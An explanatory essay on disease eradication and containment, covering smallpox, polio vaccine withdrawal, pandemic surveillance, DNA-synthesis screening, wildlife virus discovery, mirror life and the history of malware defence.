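Edward Jenner, who introduced vaccination, was already predicting the "annihilation" of smallpox in 1801 (Miller, Barrett and Henderson, *Control and Eradication*). WHO began a global campaign in 1959 and expanded it in 1967, when the disease still killed 1.5 to 2 million people a year.

Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication. The virus had no animal host in which to survive once people stopped infecting one another. Nearly everyone who caught it developed an unmistakable rash, and patients were seldom infectious before they looked ill. Searchers could show villagers a picture and ask if they had seen anyone with that rash. The freeze-dried vaccine survived for weeks in tropical heat, one dose protected for years, and a new volunteer could learn to use the forked needle in minutes.

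In December 1966 the American doctor William Foege faced a smallpox outbreak in eastern Nigeria without enough vaccine for everyone. He and his colleagues looked for every case and vaccinated the people around it, and the outbreak died out. This method, ring vaccination, meant the campaign did not have to vaccinate everybody. It worked because smallpox spread fairly slowly and because the vaccine usually prevented illness even when given two or three days after exposure.

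Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, was the last person to catch smallpox naturally. He fell ill in October 1977 and recovered, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. By Barrett's figures, international donors spent about $100 million over roughly ten years, and the world has since saved about $1.35 billion a year. At a 3% discount rate, the benefit was about 450 times the cost. Donors covered only about a third of the spending in developing countries, so the ratio falls to about 150 when everyone's spending is counted, though those countries would have spent some of that money on control anyway.

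The United States alone saved about $150 million a year in vaccination costs, so it would have profited even if it had paid all the international funding itself. Even so, the campaign was short of money, and its leaders later wrote that it had nearly failed.

Most campaigns to eradicate a disease have failed, and smallpox is an exception. WHO launched a campaign against malaria in 1955 and gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969. Sri Lanka had cut its reported malaria cases to 17 in 1963, then relaxed its spraying, and had about half a million cases a year by the end of the decade. A fair estimate of the returns from eradication campaigns would have to include the malaria campaign.

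### What remained of smallpox

In August 1978, ten months after Maalin fell ill, Janet Parker caught smallpox in England. She worked as a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. She died the next month. A government inquiry thought the virus had travelled up a duct, but nobody has proved the route. In 1966 another photographer from the same studio had been the first known patient in an outbreak of more than 70 cases of a mild form of the disease. Investigators at the time did not connect that outbreak with the laboratory.

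After Parker's death, WHO persuaded other laboratories to destroy their smallpox virus or hand it over. Since the 1980s there have been two official stocks, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and one in Russia, now at the Vector institute in Siberia. WHO's member governments agreed in 1996 to destroy both by June 1999, but have postponed the destruction ever since.

Those who want the stocks destroyed argue that an accident or theft at one of these laboratories could bring the disease back, and that scientists already have vaccines, drugs and the virus's genetic sequence. Those who want to keep them reply that researchers need live virus to test new drugs, and that someone else may have kept samples. The second worry has a basis, since the Soviet Union secretly produced smallpox as a weapon while supplying vaccine to the eradication campaign. In 2014, a scientist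 clearing out a cold room at a US government site in Maryland also found six forgotten vials of smallpox, two of which still held live virus.

In 2017 news emerged that a Canadian team had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox that was apparently extinct in nature, from synthetic DNA. Critics said the work showed the world that someone could do the same with smallpox. The researchers replied that this had been clear in principle for years and that they wanted a safer vaccine. The experiment weakened both the case for destroying the remaining smallpox stocks and the case for keeping them. Destroying them can no longer guarantee that the virus is gone for good, but scientists who needed it again could remake it. Containment also now requires checking what customers order from the companies that make DNA, as well as guarding the two remaining stocks, and most of that checking is voluntary.

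Countries stopped vaccinating the general public against smallpox by the early 1980s. This saves money, but the population has lost its immunity, and about two-thirds of the people now alive have never had the vaccine. Since 2022, mpox, a milder related disease that the smallpox vaccine also protects against, has spread to more than 100 countries. Several governments keep stocks of the vaccine in case smallpox returns.

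Eradication therefore replaced a large yearly toll with a small risk of many deaths at once. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a release that kills 10 million people, the average is 10,000 deaths a year, compared with at least 1.5 million before the campaign. The yearly chance would have to reach 15% to cancel the benefit, or 1.5% if a release killed 100 million. Smallpox eradication still looks very worthwhile, even though people must keep guarding freezers, screening DNA orders and replacing old vaccine.

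### Polio and its vaccine

Maalin later worked as a polio vaccinator in Somalia and died of malaria during a campaign there in 2013. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), an alliance of WHO, the charity Rotary International and others, began in 1988, when polio was paralysing an estimated 350,000 children a year. It has cut that number by more than 99.9%.

Polio is much harder to find than smallpox. Of the three types of poliovirus, type 1 paralyses about 1 in 200 of the people it infects, and type 2 about 1 in 2,000. By the time a doctor sees one paralysed child, hundreds of people may be carrying the virus, so it is too late to contain it by vaccinating only the people around that child. Instead, vaccinators try to reach every child under five several times, and laboratories test sewage for undetected virus.

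There are two kinds of polio vaccine. The injected one contains killed virus and cannot cause polio, but it does much less than the oral one to stop the virus multiplying in the gut and spreading where sanitation is poor. The oral one contains live, weakened virus. It costs little, and a volunteer can give it as two drops on the tongue. The weakened virus multiplies in the gut, which builds immunity there, and vaccinated children pass it on to others, who often become immune too.

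The oral vaccine contains a weakened virus that mutates as it multiplies, and some mutations restore its ability to paralyse. This can happen within weeks in a vaccinated child, and the old oral vaccine against all three types of poliovirus paralysed 200 to 400 people a year this way. Where few children are immune, the weakened virus can also pass from child to child for months until it spreads and paralyses much as wild polio does. Health workers call this circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus. It rarely spreads far where most children are vaccinated, so these outbreaks are a sign of too little vaccination.

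### The withdrawal of 2016

Wild type 2 poliovirus was last seen in 1999. After that, the only type 2 virus paralysing people came from the vaccine, and the type 2 component accounted for over 90% of cases of circulating vaccine-derived polio, according to GPEI's *OPV Cessation*. Removing that component seemed clearly right, and over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the old oral vaccine with one that covered only types 1 and 3. Those that relied on oral vaccine also had to add at least one injected dose, which covers all three types.

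Roland Sutter, then at WHO, gave an early verdict in the title of an article, *Study shows "the switch" was a success*. He later helped write the official evaluation, *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), which concluded that "the switch was a failure". A draft from GPEI (2024) had called it "an unqualified failure". In the eight years after the switch, type 2 vaccine-derived virus paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, or more than 400 a year, and GPEI spent more than $1.8 billion fighting the outbreaks. From January 2010 to April 2016 there had been 318 cases in 15 countries, or about 50 a year.

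Children born after the withdrawal had no gut immunity to type 2. When an outbreak began, the main remedy was a live type 2 vaccine from a reserve stock, which could start another outbreak among children the vaccinators missed. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, laboratories identified 26 separate type 2 strains that had reverted and spread, 22 of them from vaccine used inside the country. Responses therefore had to be fast and wide enough to end an outbreak.

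Pakistan and Syria managed this early on. Nigeria and Congo did not, and the virus spread to their neighbours. In the fourth year after the withdrawal, 42% of detections came from areas that recent vaccination rounds in the same country had left out, and for 44% the next round came more than three months later. Cases rose from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth and over 1,000 in the fifth. Molodecky and Sutter also blame the programme's leaders for failing to see how serious the problem was. Nigeria's capacity to respond had shrunk after the country got rid of wild polio. That success had made the effort look less necessary, and containment of the vaccine virus weakened.

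The organisers did not meet all the conditions they had set for going ahead. An annex from GPEI (2024) marks the standard for surveillance as "not met", because seven type 2 outbreaks were spreading undetected at the time. Injected vaccine was also in short supply.

The headline figure somewhat overstates the harm. If type 2 outbreaks had continued at the old rate, they would have caused about 400 cases over those eight years, so the excess is about 2,900. GPEI attributes up to 38% of paralysis caused directly by the vaccine to type 2, which suggests that the withdrawal prevented 600 to 1,200 such cases. That leaves a net increase of around 2,000 paralysed children. This estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how many outbreaks the old vaccine would have started as countries cut back their campaigns.

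Since 2021 vaccinators have used a new type 2 vaccine, nOPV2, whose designers altered the virus to make it less likely to revert. It reverts much less often than the old vaccine but has still started some outbreaks. Waiting for it also did harm. According to Molodecky and Sutter, some outbreak responses came late because health officials feared the vaccine they already had and were waiting for nOPV2.

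GPEI will eventually have to withdraw types 1 and 3 from the oral vaccine as well. Molodecky and Sutter want it to wait until WHO's experts have certified the end of wild polio and no vaccine-derived outbreak has lasted more than six months. They suggest withdrawing region by region, starting where the risk is lowest, and deciding in advance what would count as failure. A failed first step would then harm fewer children and leave time to stop, whereas in 2016 every country took the risk in the same fortnight. The stakes are higher than in 2016 because type 1 paralyses ten times as many of the people it infects as type 2, the type withdrawn then.

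### Whether to carry on to zero

The table shows the number of people paralysed each year. Most of the figures come from a July 2026 update by WHO (2026).

| Kind of virus | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild (all type 1) | 12 | 99 | 52 | at least 53 |
| Vaccine-derived, type 2 | 396 | 448 | 227 | 65 by 28 July |
| Vaccine-derived, type 1 | 134 | 11 | 3 | 22 by 28 July |
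| Vaccine-derived, type 3 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 8 by 28 July |

Wild polio persists only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Pakistan had reported 11 cases by the start of December 2026, down from 31 in 2025 (Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026)). Afghanistan had 42 by late October, twice as many as in all of 2025, and its officials blame the rise on the mass return of refugees from Pakistan (Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026)). Vaccine-derived type 2 polio appears to be declining, but WHO had recorded 95 vaccine-derived cases of all types by late July, against 96 at the same point in 2025.

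GPEI first aimed to eradicate polio by 2000. When Barrett wrote, the target was 2005. In 2016 the programme's independent monitors were holding it to a goal of ending transmission by the end of that year (IMB, 2016). In July 2024 the targets were to certify the end of wild polio by 2026 and of type 2 outbreaks by 2028 (WHO's *Statement of the Thirty-ninth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, 2024). By October 2025 these dates had been delayed to 2027 and 2029 (WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*). Certification normally requires years without a case, so the 2027 target for wild polio now looks unachievable.

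The budget for 2026 is $786 million, less than earlier planned (GPEI's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025)). Rotary Belux's *Polio vaccination campaign* reports that donors pledged $1.9 billion in Abu Dhabi in December 2025. That would last about two and a half years at the current rate of spending.

Some veterans of the smallpox campaign were among the first to propose giving up on eradicating polio. Isao Arita, who led the smallpox campaign in its last years, and two colleagues argued in *Science* in 2006 that the world should settle for effective control of polio. Twenty years of missed targets have strengthened their case. Measles still kills around 100,000 people a year, most of them children, and the money spent finding the last polio infections could pay for many measles vaccinations.

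The usual reply is that polio cases are few only because of the spending. In *Eradication versus Control for Poliomyelitis* (2007), Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens estimated that low-cost control could eventually leave about 200,000 children a year paralysed in poor countries, and that control strict enough to prevent this would cost more in the long run than eradication. The type 2 outbreaks support their argument by showing how quickly the virus spreads once immunity lapses. But they also show how hard it is to stop using the oral vaccine, and eradication brings no savings until that happens.

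Barrett cited an estimate that the world would save $1.5 billion a year once it stopped vaccinating against polio. At a 3% discount rate, those savings are worth $50 billion now, so a year of the programme at $786 million pays for itself if it brings at least a 1.6% chance of eradication. But WHO now advises countries to keep giving the injected vaccine for at least ten years after the last oral dose, and many will probably never stop. If the savings were only a tenth as large, the required chance would be about 16%. A crude statistical rule, based on the 26 years without eradication since the first deadline, puts the chance of achieving it next year at 1 in 28, or 3.6%. On these figures, the decision depends mostly on whether countries will ever stop vaccinating. The calculation leaves out the value of preventing paralysis and the cost of controlling polio without eradicating it, both of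 which favour continuing the programme.

Even eradicating polio completely would leave some virus to guard, because the factories that make the injected vaccine grow live poliovirus. In 2017 a spill at a Dutch plant infected a worker, who shed type 2 virus for several weeks. A certification scheme already exists for facilities that keep the virus and is listed in GPEI's *27th meeting of the Global Commission for the Certification of Eradication* (2026). Newer production methods that do not need disease-causing virus may eventually remove this risk.

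In GPEI's *Closing the final gaps*, Rotary's representative also argues that the campaign has built surveillance, laboratories and rapid response that protect people against other diseases. These would be just as useful under permanent control, so they are a reason to fund the programme but not to insist on eradication. However, Rotary's members have raised money for four decades to end polio, and they might give less to a programme with no end.

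## Watching for pandemics year after year

Eradication deals with one known disease at a time, and new ones keep appearing. *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure* (Aatresh and Lipsitch, 2025) cites an estimate that about 60% of emerging disease events begin when a microbe crosses from animals to people. *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (Esvelt, 2021), testimony to the US Congress by an MIT biotechnologist, lists five pandemics since 1889 that each killed more than a million people. That is about one every 26 years, or a nearly 4% chance each year, and the list leaves out HIV. Health agencies cannot stop new infections from appearing, so they try to detect them while few people are ill.

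### From the first patient to an international alarm

Doctors discover most outbreaks by noticing something odd, such as several pneumonia patients who work at the same market. They tell the local health office and send samples to a laboratory, which tests for the usual causes. If those tests find nothing, technicians sequence the genetic material in the samples and compare it with that of known microbes. Doctors in Wuhan noticed such a cluster in late December 2019. Scientists published the new virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and laboratories elsewhere had tests for it within days.

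The oldest permanent system is the WHO's influenza network, which has run since 1952 (TimesLIVE, *US exit from the WHO marks a new era in global health*, 2026). Laboratories in about 130 countries test patients all year and send some of the viruses to a few specialized centres. Twice a year, experts from these centres review which strains are spreading and how they are changing, then choose the strains for the next vaccine. They have to choose months ahead because production takes so long (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

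Doctors only see people who seek care. Sewage carries traces of virus from almost everyone in a city, including people who feel well, so one sample can stand in for thousands of tests. But the usual sewage test detects only particular viruses and will miss a new one. Untargeted sequencing avoids this by reading fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, including any from microbes nobody has seen before. This is expensive because very few of the fragments come from any one human virus. If a virus makes up 1 in 10 million fragments, a laboratory must read a billion fragments to find a hundred from that virus.

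Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that covers nearly every country, a government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious event. It considers whether the event is serious, is unusual, could spread abroad, or might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, it must notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO's director-general can then declare an international emergency on the advice of an expert committee. Aatresh and Lipsitch count seven such declarations between 2009 and 2022.

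WHO cannot force a government to report honestly, and a government that does can be worse off for it. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. Governments that let in nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they expect other countries to use what the inspectors learn against them.

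### What ten days are worth

If infections double every three days, they grow about tenfold in ten days (2^(10/3) ≈ 10). If officials find an outbreak ten days earlier, they might therefore find it at about 100 infections instead of 1,000. One city's health department might be able to trace the contacts of 100 people, but probably not of 1,000. If infections double every ten days, finding the outbreak ten days earlier only halves its size.

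With untargeted sequencing, a laboratory must read roughly ten times as many fragments to find a virus when a tenth as many people have it. At the growth rate in this calculation, ten times the sequencing would detect the virus ten days earlier.

Those days help only if people act on the warning. If officials spend them confirming and debating the result, the outbreak will be as large when they act as it would have been without the warning. Sen Pei and two colleagues at Columbia University estimated in 2020 that adopting the same restrictions one week earlier that March would have prevented about half of the U.S. COVID-19 deaths reported by early May. The simple calculation, with a three-day doubling time, would give four-fifths, so it probably exaggerates the benefit.

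### Money after the outbreak

Funding tends to rise after an outbreak and fall during the quiet years that follow. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government gave hospitals about $515 million a year to prepare for emergencies. By 2020 this had fallen to about $275 million, a cut of more than 60% after inflation. In December 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Congress voted $5.4 billion in emergency money. Sixteen months later, Zika was spreading through the Americas and Congress had not yet funded a response, so the White House moved $510 million of the Ebola money to Zika.

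The cuts of 2025 went further. The Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had paid for disease surveillance in dozens of poor countries. In June the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began closing ten research centres that collected viruses that can jump from animals to people. SafetyNews New Zealand's *Pandemic vaccine research canned* (2025) reports that the centres had a projected budget of $82 million and that the NIH judged their work "unsafe". The administration also proposed cutting the national sewage-monitoring programme's budget from about $125 million a year to $25 million. Environmental Health News' *U.S. halts pandemic preparedness research despite virus threats beyond Covid* quotes the Caltech biologist Pamela Bjorkman calling it absurd to stop such research because COVID-19 was over.

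On 22 January 2026 the United States completed its withdrawal from WHO. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) cites WHO's mishandling of COVID-19, failure to reform and lack of independence from member governments. The United States had stopped paying WHO and recalled all its staff, and it planned to work directly with other countries. According to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, the Infectious Diseases Society of America warned that the country would lose its place in the influenza network. Direct agreements can replace some of this cooperation, and the United States has signed health agreements with more than a dozen African governments. But nobody knows where the next outbreak will start, so a network that covers nearly every country is valuable.

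WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, although the United States took no part in the final talks (CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). The agreement is not yet in force, and governments cannot sign it until they settle an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that come from them. In May 2026 WHO announced that its members needed more time, and two weeks of talks that November also ended without an agreed text. The target is now May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

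The dispute goes back to at least 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird-flu samples to WHO because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the 2025 agreement, manufacturers that join the sharing system would offer WHO 20% of their output during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. African governments have proposed that samples and data stay in the country or region of origin until a manufacturer signs a firm contract (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Some other governments reply that companies can get the genetic sequences anyway. The European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, blames ideological polarization (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

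Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, gives a more hopeful account of the September round. Delegates said positions were converging, though they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". The delay matters because a government with a new virus on its territory has more reason to share it quickly if it knows what it will get in return.

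### Checking orders for DNA

Surveillance is meant to detect outbreaks that have already begun, while screening DNA orders is meant to prevent deliberate ones. Laboratories routinely buy made-to-order DNA from specialized companies. Companies that screen compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and hold suspicious orders until a person has reviewed them.

American companies began screening synthetic DNA orders voluntarily after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and the government issued its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 2026). On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy with penalties. From October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers.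 A supplier must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with software that NIST, a government institute, has tested. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The rule does not bind private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The gap is larger abroad. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide publicly show that they screen. In many countries this is because the government has never considered screening, not because anyone opposes it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an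 inflection point*, think American rules could spread if foreign companies had to follow them to sell in the United States.

Cheaper equipment weakens screening the way centrifuges weakened nuclear inspection. Benchtop machines now let a laboratory make its own DNA, with no supplier to check the order. The new policy requires these machines to block any job that approved software has not cleared. But it covers only new machines, as the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), and NIST may not get the money it needs to do its part.

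AI creates a different problem for screening, which flags sequences that resemble known dangers. AI tools can design proteins that behave like a known dangerous one but have an unfamiliar sequence. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that screening software missed many such designs. The software's makers released a patch that caught most of them, but better design tools will require further patches. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins so that suppliers can tell where a design came from. The mark helps only if the designer used a tool that adds it.

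The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in June 2026 to ask Congress for a screening law covering every manufacturer (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Bills are pending in both chambers. Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to support them, because they now compete with firms that save money by not screening.

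*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), an article from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a target for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening orders, and 90% recognizing dangerous ones in realistic tests. Even if suppliers met both targets, nearly three in ten could still miss a dangerous order, so screening can make an attack harder but cannot rule it out.

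### Vaccines and cleaner air

A vaccine against a whole family of viruses could protect people from undiscovered members of that family. Aatresh and Lipsitch list 26 families with at least one virus that infects humans, and regulators have approved a human vaccine against at least one virus in 16 of them. Most of those vaccines protect against one or a few viruses, and scientists have tried for decades to make a vaccine that works against all influenza.

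The alternative is to make a new vaccine quickly. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in less than two days, but testing and manufacture took most of a year. Governments and companies now aim for 100 days. That would save many lives, but if infections doubled every three days, a single case would in theory become about 11 billion in that time, more than the number of people alive. Other measures have to slow the outbreak until the vaccine arrives.

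Cleaner indoor air could reduce infections even if no one knows which virus is coming. Filters remove airborne particles, and ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling disable microbes as the air circulates. Suppose people in a poorly ventilated room each have a 30% chance of catching a disease in a day. If filters and lamps cut the dose they inhale to a sixth, the chance falls to about 6%.

The effect on an epidemic depends on how many buildings have the equipment. Suppose each patient infects three others, and three-quarters of those infections happen through indoor air. Preventing 80% of the indoor infections lowers that number to 1.2, so the outbreak still grows. Preventing 90% lowers it to just below one, so the outbreak dies out, but this would mean treating almost every building, including homes.

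The evidence on ultraviolet lamps in real buildings is mixed. During a 1941 measles epidemic in the Philadelphia area, about 13% of susceptible pupils caught the disease in classrooms with the lamps, compared with 54% in classrooms without them. A later trial in rural New York found little benefit, perhaps because the children infected one another on school buses. A recent trial in South Australian care homes found no clear effect on its main measure, though a secondary analysis suggested about 12% fewer infections.

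Newer lamps use a shorter wavelength, called far-UVC, that barely penetrates skin, so they could shine directly on people. Researchers still have to determine how much ozone the lamps produce and whether years of exposure are safe. Clean air would also reduce colds and influenza every winter, which gives building owners a reason to pay for it between pandemics. Because the filters and lamps would have to be replaced indefinitely, cleaning the air is a better form of containment rather than a decisive fix.

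### Searching for viruses in wildlife

Another proposal is to find dangerous viruses in animals before they infect people. USAID's PREDICT programme tried this from 2009 to 2020 in more than 30 countries. Its teams took over 500,000 samples, mostly from more than 70,000 animals, and detected over 800 new viruses. Aatresh and Lipsitch report that only one of these was a new species known to cause human disease, and that the researchers found it while helping to investigate an outbreak in people. Supporters wanted a much larger effort, and *Relevance of national, regional and global virome projects on pandemics prediction* defends the Global Virome Project, a worldwide catalogue whose planned cost of $1.2 billion over ten years is small compared with the losses from one pandemic.

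In October 2021 USAID announced DEEP VZN, a $125 million successor to PREDICT. It aimed to collect more than 800,000 samples, according to the Lewiston Tribune (2023). Two months later, two White House biosecurity officials privately advised USAID to shut the programme down because it might start a pandemic. USAID ended it in 2023, citing "the relative risks and impact of our programming", as BMJ Group reported. Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* reports that field work had not yet begun, so the programme's safety in practice remains unknown.

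Animals known to carry dangerous viruses have bitten field workers and sometimes infected them, and laboratories sometimes have accidents too. Esvelt worries more about the knowledge that some experiments could produce. No one would bother to make a virus as a weapon without good reason to think it would spread, and nobody currently knows of a new virus that certainly would. If experiments identified one, everyone could learn about it once the results were published. He compares these experiments to nuclear tests and says they make up well under 1% of virology. He wants governments to stop funding them and spend the money on early warning.

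His estimate that thousands of people could then make such a virus is less reliable. He starts with about two million science doctorates and assumes that one in twenty has relevant training and one in twenty of those is skilled enough, which gives 5,000. If both fractions were one in a hundred, the estimate would be 200, still many more people than have ever controlled a nuclear weapon.

Esvelt also argues that discovering viruses early does little for vaccines, because designing a vaccine is already fast. Aatresh and Lipsitch support this claim. They found 11 viruses that scientists had isolated from animals or insects before the first recorded human outbreak. Three of these (mpox, Zika and Rift Valley fever) later caused notable outbreaks. Zika and Rift Valley fever have no licensed human vaccine, and the mpox vaccines were originally made for smallpox.

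Lowen, Runstadler and Lakdawala (2026), in *The value of virological research in wildlife*, call this an unfair test, like judging a fitness programme by its Olympic medals. The people who discover a virus can help others long before a vaccine exists, for instance by warning villagers about a bat colony that carries Marburg virus or farmers about influenza in migrating birds. But these examples mostly concern viruses that scientists already know to be dangerous, which Aatresh and Lipsitch deliberately left out of their study. Lowen and colleagues also concede that just cataloguing unknown viruses currently has little direct benefit for public health, so the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests.

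A discovery programme could do more harm than good even if it raised the risk of an accident or attack only slightly. Suppose the chance of a natural pandemic is 4% a year and the programme prevented a tenth of them. That would lower the yearly chance by 0.4 percentage points, so the programme would do net harm if it raised the yearly chance of an equally bad accident or attack by more than that. If an attacker released several viruses and did five times the harm, the threshold would fall to 0.08 points. PREDICT's results suggest that a programme would prevent less than a tenth of natural pandemics. The added risk would also be permanent, because people would still know the published results after a government closed the laboratory.

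Esvelt expects stopping to buy time to build defences, though he does not claim it would work forever. He thinks other countries would probably not do the work for some years if the United States and its allies gave it up.

### An organism nobody has built

With mirror life, scientists have proposed stopping even earlier. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. All known organisms use left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism could endanger much of life on Earth, and asked researchers not to make one (CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*). Some of them had previously hoped to build mirror cells.

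Immune systems recognize and destroy bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail against mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might fail too. A mirror bacterium that found enough food could then spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. These risks are inferred from known biology, and nobody can safely test them on the organism. Mirror life remains hypothetical, and the 2024 group thought it was at least a decade away.

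Little would be lost by not creating a living mirror cell. Mirror molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without such a cell. Deciding where research should stop is harder. A mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins would make such drugs cheaper, but would also be a step toward a mirror cell. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds near-agreement that nobody should create the organism, but says preventing it is harder than one might think. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, describes a campaign by some scientists to ban the research or restrict it heavily.

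No industry depends on mirror life, and no country has a stock of it to give up, so abstaining now has the advantage that Kneese saw in leaving nuclear power early. If everyone abstains, there is no hazard to contain. But the tools needed to make mirror life will get cheaper, and each new generation of scientists will have to make the same choice, so somebody will have to keep checking. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible way to detect mirror organisms, which would help.

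## Containing malware from the first worms to automatic updates

Scientists can still decide not to build a mirror cell, but malware has been spreading since the early 1980s, and anyone with a computer can write more of it. Defenders have contained it for four decades but have not come close to eliminating it. One reason is a mathematical limit on what any detector can do. A more important reason is that finding one software flaw takes far less work than repairing them all.

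### Why no program can detect every virus

In *Computer Viruses*, the American computer scientist Fred Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Cohen (1984) had already proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that nobody can write a perfect virus detector.

Suppose somebody has written a perfect virus detector, which examines any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus. An attacker could then write a program that uses a copy of the detector to check itself. If the answer is "virus", the program does nothing harmful. If the answer is "not a virus", it infects another program. Either answer would be wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

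Good detectors are still possible. David Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that every detector must be wrong about some program but could still be right nearly all the time. Its errors may be missed viruses or false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags 1 clean file in 1,000 would flag 200 on a computer with 200,000 clean files, and the owner would stop reading the warnings. Another option is to confine a suspicious program without deciding whether it is a virus, for instance by letting it change only a temporary copy of the user's files.

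Cohen pointed out that any particular virus can be caught. His example wrote 1234567 as the first line of every program it infected, so a scanner could refuse to run programs that began that way. An attacker who knew this could change the line to 123456. Antivirus companies and malware authors have repeated this exchange ever since. The companies collect new malware, pick out a distinctive piece of its code, called a signature, and send it to their customers' scanners. Malware authors then alter the code until the scanners miss it. The only policy Cohen could prove safe was complete isolation, which would also cut people off from everyone else's work.

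### One flaw against a million

Most malware gets in through mistakes in ordinary software or by tricking users. In 2001 Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, used a simple example to show why defenders find it so hard to get ahead of the mistakes. A large program has a million flaws, and each would take a billion hours of testing, on average, to turn up. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one flaw a year. A defender with 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000. But that is only 1% of the total, so there is just a 1% chance that it includes the one the attacker found. (Anderson printed 100,000 flaws and 10%, apparently a slip. The correct figures make his argument stronger.)

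If only one flaw in a hundred affects security, the attacker needs 100,000 hours to find a useful one, still a hundredth of the defender's effort. Anderson saw two better approaches. A single change, such as a new compiler, might remove a large share of the flaws at once, or designers might make the critical part of a system small enough to check completely.

Many people who could reduce the danger have little reason to. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer owner might spend $100 on protection against viruses but not even $1 to stop the machine from being used to attack somebody else. Governments can also have a reason to leave flaws unfixed. An American spy agency that discovers a flaw in Windows can report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep it secret and use it against twice as many Europeans and Japanese.

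### Response teams and patches

The first worm to disrupt much of the internet, written by Cornell graduate student Robert Morris, appeared on 2 November 1988. Unlike a virus, a worm spreads across networks by itself, without attaching to other programs. According to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, Morris's worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet. It got in through two flaws in common software and through weak passwords. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It apparently did no permanent damage, but a few changes to the code could have made it destructive.

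Experts at different sites had duplicated one another's work and sometimes produced conflicting remedies. Weeks later, the Defense Department's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. The National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) lists it among several new teams that offered help around the clock. Another worm in October 1989 showed that the teams communicated badly. In 1990 they formed an association, FIRST, which still exists.

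GAO's auditors also noticed that known flaws sometimes went unrepaired, a problem no response team could solve. In the months after the worm, intruders entered several computers through one such flaw. In one case the manufacturer had not supplied a repair, and in another the site had not installed the one supplied.

At first, manufacturers released each patch when it was ready, which left administrators with a stream of unplanned work. In 2003 Microsoft began collecting its patches for release on a fixed day, now the second Tuesday of each month. Microsoft's *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday* (2023) says that other manufacturers followed, and that the number of patches has grown. A schedule can delay a finished patch by several weeks. On the day the patch comes out, attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out the flaw. For many users, the most dangerous period is therefore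 the patch gap, the time between a patch becoming public and reaching their machines.

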